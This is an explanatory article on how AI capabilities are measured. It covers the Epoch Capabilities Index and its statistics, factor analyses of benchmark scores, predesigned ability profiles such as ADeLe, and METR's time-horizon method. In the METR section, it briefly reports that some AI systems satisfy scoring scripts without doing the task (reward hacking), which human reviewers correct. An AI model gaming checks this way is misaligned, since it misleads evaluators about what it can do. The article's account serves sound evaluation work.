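The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. The index uses a form of item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that jointly estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of tasks.

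Ho and colleagues start from a simple assumption. If a benchmark is far too hard for a model, the model scores 0%, and if it is far too easy, the model scores 100%. In between, the score rises roughly in a straight line with ability. Real benchmarks mix easier and harder tasks, so the transitions should be gradual, and an S-shaped logistic curve describes them well:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

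Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the exponent is zero and the score is 50%. Solving for the exponent gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *a*(*C* − *D*).

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. Once the slope is known, a score gives the distance between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty.

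Take two benchmarks with a slope of 1, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 3:

| Ability *C* | Easy benchmark (*D* = 0) | Hard benchmark (*D* = 3) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 85.7% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 97.5% |

When ability rises from 2 to 4, the score on the easy benchmark rises by 10 percentage points and the score on the hard one by 46. Both gains reflect the same change in ability, and the plain average rises by 28 points. When ability rises by the same amount again, the average rises by only 12 points, so someone who followed it would think that progress had slowed.

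### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50%, while a new model was tested only on the hard one and scored 73%. We can't tell from the scores alone how far apart the models are, because we don't yet know how much harder the second benchmark is.

A third model that was tested on both benchmarks can supply the missing information. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set both slopes to 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. The third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard one, which is log-odds of −1, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the model's ability, at 3. The new model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The old model scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0. The new model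 is therefore 4 units more able than the old one, and we would expect it to score 98% on the easy benchmark, on which it was never tested.

Errors in the third model's scores also affect the estimates for other models. If it had a better harness on the hard benchmark and scored 38% instead of 27%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would drop from 3 to about 2.5. The estimated abilities of the new model and every other model tested only on the hard benchmark would drop by the same amount.

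With real data, many models connect each pair of benchmarks, so one odd result distorts the estimates less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds. The published index had grown to 41 benchmarks by the time of Epoch AI's *Overview*.

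The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences unchanged. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all slopes leaves *a*(*C* − *D*) unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose two values to fix the scale, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

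### Which benchmarks count most

Nobody chooses weights for the ECI, but some results still influence it more than others, partly because benchmarks differ in slope, or how quickly scores rise with ability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply when they are close to its difficulty, while WeirdML separates models over a wider range.

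The other reason is saturation. The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens toward both ends, where a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in estimated ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that a score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4 would place a model at an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The margin is about five times wider at 95% because the logistic curve is about five times flatter there. The post describes the assumptions behind its curves as very simplified.

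The effective weights in ECI therefore differ from model to model. A weak model's score depends mostly on old, easy benchmarks, while a strong model's depends mostly on recent, hard ones. In the Intelligence Index, by contrast, HLE-Diamond counts for 10% whatever a model scores on it.

### The Bayesian revision and the problem of perfect scores

The original method produced a single best estimate for each model. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) replaced it with a method that produces a probability distribution for each model. The new method starts with a wide range of possible abilities, difficulties and slopes, and gives more probability to combinations that make the observed scores likely. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's distribution and a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

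This lets us state how likely one model is to be more capable than another, meaning that it has a higher latent ability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable at 72% when compared with Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% when compared with Claude Fable 5.1. The revision changed scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023.

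The new method calculates how likely a score is by modeling noise with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. It assumes that noise shrinks near both ends of that range. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they would vary by about 4 points around an expected 95%. The amount of noise can differ between benchmarks.

The beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first clips the scores, replacing 100% with 99.9% and 0% with 0.1%. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of 99.9% affects the results.

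This happens because, under the beta distribution, a score affects the estimated ability through its log-odds, which grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. They are 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. A perfect score therefore has log-odds a third higher when clipped at 99.99% than when clipped at 99.9%, though the model's answers are the same. On a test of 200 questions, a model that misses one has log-odds of 5.3, and a model that misses none has 6.9 if its score is clipped at 99.9%. That gap of 1.6 is as large as the gap between scores of 50% and 83%. The curve is flat near the top, which reduces the effect on the estimated ability but does not remove it.

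This problem barely affected the older method, which minimized squared differences between scores, because 99.9% and 99.99% differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. Perfect scores are also most common among the strongest models, whose values attract the most attention. Epoch AI reduces the problem somewhat by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Another possible remedy is to model the number of right and wrong answers directly. A perfect score then needs no clipping, and 50 out of 50 counts as weaker evidence than 1,000 out of 1,000.

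### The latest values

Epoch AI refits the whole ECI whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested that model again. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 before a revision raised it to 169, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* for the earlier figure. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, then broke GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 with a score of 174.

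We can use the formula to convert a 5-point lead back into benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI, the expected score rises from 99.3% at 169 to 99.8% at 174, a negligible difference. On WeirdML, it rises from 87% to 91%, and on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, it rises from 48% to 60%. A lead at the top of the index therefore depends mainly on a few hard benchmarks.

The intervals help in judging smaller leads. In Epoch AI's table of results up to the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous record holder, has 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the new record may not reflect any difference in ability. The two anchor models have no intervals because the method fixes their values. Uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors. StableLM,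 a small open model from April 2023, has an interval from 33 to 72.

### The case for a single number

The best argument for the ECI is how many models it covers. A model needs only four suitable benchmark results to be placed on the scale, and those four can differ from model to model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to rate the models in thousands of academic papers, which would have been impossible with any single benchmark.

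Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* emphasizes long-term trends. Scores range from 96 for LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in February 2023, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. A benchmark on which LLaMA-7B scores well above zero would be useless for comparing today's best models. The index also has no maximum, so it doesn't saturate as a benchmark does.

This resistance to saturation depends on test makers continuing to supply harder benchmarks. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks also start out poor. When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, all the results lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then tends to overestimate the difficulty.

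One number also describes the data fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicts with the actual scores. On average, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the abilities were estimated from the same scores. Some of the remaining 19 to 29% is probably due to specialization.

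### The case against

A single score doesn't show how much weight each benchmark carries. Readers of the Intelligence Index can look up the weights and recalculate the total, but in the ECI the weights depend on the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties and on which benchmarks Epoch AI has collected. The collection contains almost no cybersecurity tests, for example, so a model could become much better at hacking while its ECI barely changed. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that 34 benchmarks had to be added to build a separate index for cybersecurity. Anthropic's version of the ECI uses the same method with additional internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, so its values may differ from Epoch AI's.

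Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit this bias. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also reports some evidence that open-weight models are more aggressively optimized for benchmarks, in which case the index would understate the gap between them and closed models.

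A composite index can also underrate specialists. Suppose two benchmarks both have difficulty 0 and slope 1. A specialist scores 98% on the first and 27% on the second, while a generalist scores 63% on both. The original fitting method gives both models an ability of about 0.5, and their plain averages are almost the same too. Yet the specialist is much better for someone who needs only the skill that the first benchmark tests.

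Milder versions of this occur in the real data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard these results as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. More elaborate statistical models are needed to determine whether such patterns amount to separate abilities.

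Epoch AI partly addresses this problem by publishing separate values for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's ability using only the benchmarks in one field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra had 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering when its general ECI was 166. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, 164, but a higher software engineering value, 167. A company choosing between the two for programming by their general ECI would have picked GPT-6 Astra, the weaker model in software engineering by this measure.

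These separate values cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming, because the slopes and difficulties come from a fit to general ability. If models improved unusually fast in mathematics, their mathematics scores would climb steeply relative to general ability, and the fit would give those benchmarks steeper slopes. With a steeper slope, a given rise in score counts as fewer ECI points, so the faster progress would largely disappear from the result. Sudden jumps by one model or family of models remain visible.

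The deepest problem may be that the scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI describes it as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that equality comes from the logistic curve. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, and the scores alone might not be enough to choose between the curves. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gaps with familiar ones, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On their original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so o1-mini at its high setting, with 2.16, is about half that gap above GPT-4. They admit that intuitions about such gaps are vague. They also tie the scale to time horizons, which have a real unit, though that conversion depends on a trend fitted to existing models.

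### What survives a change of index

Two indices can disagree about which of two models is better. In the ECI, the probability that GPT-6 Astra has higher ability than Claude Opus 5.5 is 72%, but Claude Opus 5.5 led by a point in the Intelligence Index. Both indices rank GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1, with a probability of 99% in the ECI. As a rough rule, close rankings are more likely than clear ones to reverse under another index.

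In *Frontier Lag*, a larger test case, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor use ECI to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are. They searched a database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluate language models, in fields such as medicine, law and education. For each paper, they calculated how far the tested model's ECI was below that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by 4.07 points a year.

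One study of which models papers test used the ECI as its main scale and added Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings and the Intelligence Index as checks. The three scales have little in common, since the Elo ratings come from users' votes, the Intelligence Index is a weighted average and the ECI is a latent-ability estimate. The study's basic finding, that most papers test models behind the best available, depends only on how the models rank, so any index that puts them in the same order will confirm it.

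The growth of the gap is a less robust finding, because it depends on how the scale is spaced. Suppose the typical paper tests a model that scores 130 when the best scores 135, and three years later the typical paper tests one that scores 150 when the best scores 165. The gap has grown from 5 points to 15. On a percentage scale, the same four models might score 40, 50, 90 and 96, so the gap would have shrunk from 10 points to 6, even though the models are in the same order. A figure like 4.07 points a year therefore has no meaning outside the ECI, and even the direction of the trend could change on a scale that saturates.

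Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. The odds of such a claim rise by 23% with each year of publication. These results barely depend on any index, because a paper's wording is the same however its model is scored. The rise remains when they restrict the sample to papers whose models have an Arena rating, or to those whose models appear in the Intelligence Index, so the trend is less likely to come from the particular set of models that the ECI includes.

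Whatever index is used, the size of the gap depends on when the testing took place. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text state this, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that state the date and test a model with an ECI value, the median gap is 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the smaller gap may not apply to the other papers.

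## How many separate abilities the scores reveal

The scores that the ECI's single number fails to predict could be noise, or they could come from abilities that vary separately. Psychologists have argued about a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Researchers now apply the statistical tools from that debate to tables of AI scores.

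### Principal components and factors

Benchmark scores can be drawn as a scatter plot with one axis for each benchmark and one point for each model. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, the points form a long, thin cloud. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. A model's position along this direction is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Researchers usually report what share of the total spread, or variance, each component explains.

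That share depends partly on the number of benchmarks. If *k* benchmarks have equally spread scores and every pair correlates at *r*, the first component explains

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variance. With completely unrelated benchmarks (*r* = 0), this is 20% for five benchmarks but only 5% for twenty. A large first component is therefore less impressive when it comes from a handful of tests.

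Factor analysis assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus a part that is specific to that test and includes noise. The weights are called loadings. Researchers name a factor after the tests that load most heavily on it, so a label such as "reasoning" is their interpretation. To decide how many factors to keep, they often run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than the ones it produces.

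### What the tables of scores show

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, while another analysis that year found only one, according to the ADeLe Team, a research group that designs ability profiles for AI systems. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models and 12 benchmarks and found a dominant factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because the factor looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. The same year, Ruan and colleagues used principal components to compress models' benchmark scores into a few numbers, which they used to predict performance on other tasks.

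Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, 2025) analyzes the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second was borderline significant. Tests in which a model acts step by step, such as OSWorld and a simulated software company, had positive weights in it, while two vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems had negative weights. Coding itself was not part of the pattern, since SWE-bench Verified was not among the benchmarks with the largest weights.

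The five models that scored highest on the second component all came from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so this component did not just measure general strength. Most models had not taken every test, so Burnham filled the gaps with values from the five most similar models. This may have made the table look more regular, and the first component larger, than complete data would.

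Studies from 2026 again found a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and the comparison with random data did not support keeping a second.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used more detailed data, the answers of over 4,000 open models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, ranging from one general ability to six unrelated abilities, and preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. On held-out answers, its predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.90 for a general factor alone. The benchmark factors thus add some information, but the general factor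 accounts for most of the improvement over guessing.

The smaller factors matter most at the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, the overall order changed little, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% (about 40 models) stayed there. Some turnover is inevitable, because the models with the highest totals tend to have also benefited from luck or from training for particular tests. But the leaderboard's first page would have been a poor guide for a buyer who wanted the most generally capable open model.

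The method does not always produce a dominant factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors together explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated at about −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones. A single "safety score" for these benchmarks would have averaged qualities that were negatively correlated.

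### Why correlated scores need not come from one ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation of Spearman's finding that involved no general intelligence. Suppose there are 100 small skills that vary independently, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests then have 36 skills in common on average, and their scores correlate at 36/60 = 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component explains 64% of the variance, about as much as Ilić and Gignac found for AI models. The overlap between tests is enough to produce this result without any general ability.

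AI benchmarks often rank models similarly. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks in its collection into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared their rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Similar subject matter therefore explains only a small part of the agreement. However, benchmarks in different categories can share a format or require the same careful reading of instructions.

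Model size is another common cause. Larger models usually score better on everything, so a table that includes small and large models will show correlated scores even between skills that have little else in common. Kearns examined this with 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, so size explains only part of the correlation.

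Kearns's test of whether the dominant factor is a stand-in for model size gave a less clear result. On the raw percentages, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When Kearns switched to log-odds and included size in the analysis, two factors of similar importance replaced it, explaining 41% and 36%. Leaving size out gave almost the same result, so it was the change of scale that split the dominant factor. The number of abilities an analysis finds can therefore depend on the scale used for the scores, even when the models are the same.

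Model size affects some skills more than others, which suggests that it drives more than one ability. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models did better on the general factor and also on the part of the scores specific to MMLU-Pro, a test that draws heavily on factual knowledge. The parts specific to two reasoning benchmarks barely changed with size. Training for instruction following strongly raised the part specific to that skill. It also appeared to lower the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, but this effect was much less stable. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mathematical ability was strongly associated with the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning was more closely tied to model size. A developer who trains on more data may therefore get a different mix of abilities from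 one who builds a larger model.

Release dates have a similar effect to size. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a wide range of dates inflates the correlations between tests. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, it explained 77%. So models that score well for their release date on one benchmark still tend to do so on the others.

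The detrended scores also correlate more strongly between some benchmarks than others. GSM8K (school arithmetic) correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval (short programs) but at only 0.47 with GPQA (graduate-level science), which correlated at 0.86 with MATH (competition problems). Krakauer also cites, as evidence of specialization, that most correlations turn negative once the first component is removed, but this evidence is weak. When five benchmarks count about equally in the first component, the remainders after its removal sum to roughly zero for every model, so a model with positive remainders on some benchmarks must have negative ones on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be near −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24.

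The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in the first component's share of the variance, from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from late 2024 on. The 64% figure comes from four models. Four points always fit into three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

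Epoch AI's list of questions raises the explanation that matters most for forecasts, which is that developers may simply be working on every skill at once. Burnham calls the world "contingent" if this is true and "deep" if a single underlying ability drives everything. In a deep world, progress on today's tests would also bring progress on tasks nobody has trained for, whereas in a contingent world developers would have to invest in each improvement. Burnham regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

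He suggests looking for an unusual test that developers have not trained for and checking whether it correlates with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues made such a comparison using Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a grid of abstract figures. They found that models' accuracy on the image version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. But they tested only about ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

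### How one factor can hide large gaps

The ADeLe Team argues that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities and also that their abilities are "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. In fact both can be true, because factor analysis looks at how models differ from each other, and jaggedness is about how one model's abilities differ among themselves. Take three imaginary models:

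| | Legal questions | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 10% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |
| Model C | 90% | 30% |

The two columns correlate perfectly, so one component explains all of the variance. Yet every model scores 60 points lower on visual puzzles than on legal questions. Someone who knew only that the scores formed a single factor might conclude that Model C, the best of the three, is safe to use for both.

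The ADeLe Team's other, stronger objection is that an ability cannot appear as a factor if all models have it or all lack it, because it does not vary. If every model writes grammatical English, no factor for grammar will emerge, however important grammar is. The number of factors also changes as new models replace old ones. Factor analysis has a firmer basis in psychology, because human populations are much more stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide range of tests.

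Real models also differ in which tests they are best at. In the October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, six models each led at least one of the nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 led three and GPT-6 Astra led two. Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind the leader overall but scored highest on AutomationBench-AA, which tests business workflows. Chance can produce different winners when models are close, so one narrow first place is weak evidence of a particular strength. A lead by a model that is well behind overall is more likely to reflect a real strength.

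The gap between two models can also vary within a single test. Half of the questions in HLE-Diamond require reasoning and half require knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but Claude Opus 5.5 led by 58% to 50% on the knowledge questions. Its overall lead of four points therefore came entirely from the knowledge questions.

### Profiles designed in advance

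Researchers can choose a list of abilities first and then measure each one, instead of inferring the abilities from scores. Three such lists appeared in 2025, and they differ in where the abilities come from and who or what assigns the scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of human cognitive abilities. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. They test a system on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and the total is its "AGI score". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories.

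The main question about this profile is whether a list of human abilities suits machines. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) consider some psychological concepts, such as reasoning and comprehension, meaningful for AI. But they find working memory and processing speed, two of the ten abilities in the AGI score, uninformative. In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a different taxonomy for measuring progress toward AGI, and the ADeLe Team considers it better grounded.

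Zhou and colleagues based their own profile, ADeLe, on what tasks demand. They started from an existing taxonomy that draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research, and arrived at 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each dimension has a written scale from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above, with three example tasks per level. GPT-4o used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings largely agreed with the consensus of five people.

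To find a model's ability on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other dimension has a higher demand. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions, 62% of which it answered correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. The ability also does not depend on any other model, unlike a factor score or an ECI value.

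Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands on each dimension can explain a failure that averages would not predict. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, but the model will probably fail because the task needs level 4 on the second dimension and the model is at level 2.

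Zhou and colleagues studied 15 models. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step gained in logical and quantitative reasoning. They also gained in understanding other minds, which the researchers had not expected. A statistical model trained on the demand ratings could predict which questions a system would get right, even on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Given one question the system got right and one it got wrong, the statistical model rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73 to 85% of the time, depending on the system.

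The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check content validity, comparing what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions required. For nine of them, including sets of questions from the SAT and LSAT admission tests, none of the abilities the designers claimed to measure met the team's criteria. This result depends on how strict the criteria are, but it is a reason to look at a benchmark's questions before assuming it measures what its name suggests.

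The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. The newest systems it profiles are OpenAI's o1 and its contemporaries, so the profiles are already dated. Version 1.0 of ADeLe covers only text, and the ADeLe Team has called for new versions with harder tasks, images and agents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, mainly for policy makers. They cover nine areas of human ability, including language, creativity, vision and physical manipulation. Each area has five levels, and the highest is full human equivalence. Experts rated the AI systems of the time at level 2 or 3 in every area. The ADeLe Team accepts that this approach is simpler and useful for policy, but prefers profiles that come directly from test results. Expert judgment can cover abilities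 that have no good benchmark, such as some kinds of physical work. But nobody can recompute a level when a new model comes out, and all the models in the October 2026 index came out after these ratings.

### How the averaging rule treats uneven profiles

Anyone who turns a profile back into one number has to decide how far strengths may make up for weaknesses. Suppose one system scores 90, 90, 10 and 10 on four abilities and another scores 50 on all four. The arithmetic mean, the sum divided by four, is 50 for both. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product:

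(90 × 90 × 10 × 10)^(1/4) = 30, but (50 × 50 × 50 × 50)^(1/4) = 50.

The geometric mean also gives developers more reason to work on a system's weaknesses than the arithmetic mean does. Raising one of the uneven system's scores from 10 to 20 increases its arithmetic mean by 2.5 points and its geometric mean by 5.7. Raising one of its scores from 90 to 100 also increases the arithmetic mean by 2.5 points, but increases the geometric mean by only 0.8.

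The right rule depends on how the abilities work together. If the scores are chances of success, and a job has four independent steps that each need a different ability and must all succeed, the uneven system completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8% of such jobs and the even one completes 0.5⁴ = 6.3%, so the geometric mean ranks them correctly. If a company instead has equal numbers of four separate kinds of task, both systems complete half of the work, as the arithmetic mean implies. A user who can choose which tasks to hand over would prefer the uneven system, which succeeds 90% of the time on two of the four kinds.

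The geometric mean has practical drawbacks. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean over the ten abilities in the AGI score would be 0 instead of 57, the same as for a system that could do nothing. It is also sensitive to noise in low scores. A score of 10% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points. If the uneven system scored 4 instead of 10 on one ability by chance, its arithmetic mean would drop by 1.5 points and its geometric mean by 6. The geometric mean also needs scales on which zero means no ability, so it can't be used with the ECI or raw scores on multiple-choice tests.

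### When a profile is worth the trouble

A profile is more useful than a total when a decision depends on particular abilities. A hospital that wants to summarize patient records can ignore a model's mathematics score. A safety evaluator worried about cyberattacks needs to see that ability separately, because a low score in law could hide it in a total. Profiles also help organizations that use several models send each task to the most suitable one.

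A total score is usually enough for following progress over several years or drawing up a shortlist. It is also better when data are limited, because splitting a test into parts makes each part's score noisier. A model that answers half of 400 questions correctly has a standard error of 2.5 points. If evaluators divide the questions equally among ten abilities, each ability has 40 questions and a standard error of about 8 points. The difference between two such models on one ability has a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be chance.

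Some of the differences readers find in a profile will be due to chance. If two models are equally good at everything and are compared on ten independent abilities at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even large test collections do not cover all abilities equally well. In ADeLe, estimates for applied sciences are based on about 7,000 questions, but those for understanding other minds are based on only 343.

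Profiles are also harder to read than totals. With a total, one model is ahead or the two are tied, but with 18 dimensions each model is usually ahead on some, so the reader has to decide which dimensions matter. It is reasonable to ask this of a buyer with a specific job, who may be able to narrow the 18 dimensions to the two or three that the job needs. A newspaper reader who wants to know whether AI improved last year has no specific job in mind and will probably just average the dimensions roughly.

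## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

An ECI of 169 means little to anyone who doesn't know how other systems scored. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit. It rates a system by how long people need for the tasks that the system can complete. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The New York Times later compared the trend to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

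### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task might be to write a function or to train a program that sorts data into categories. Each one is self-contained, and a script can check the result.

METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR excludes the failed ones and takes the geometric mean of the others, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used a value from an expert instead.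 The 29% figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

Next, the AI system attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Some systems satisfy the scoring script without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, so human reviewers check suspicious runs and correct the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

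Finally, METR fits a curve to the system's results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *A* − *B* log₂ *t*

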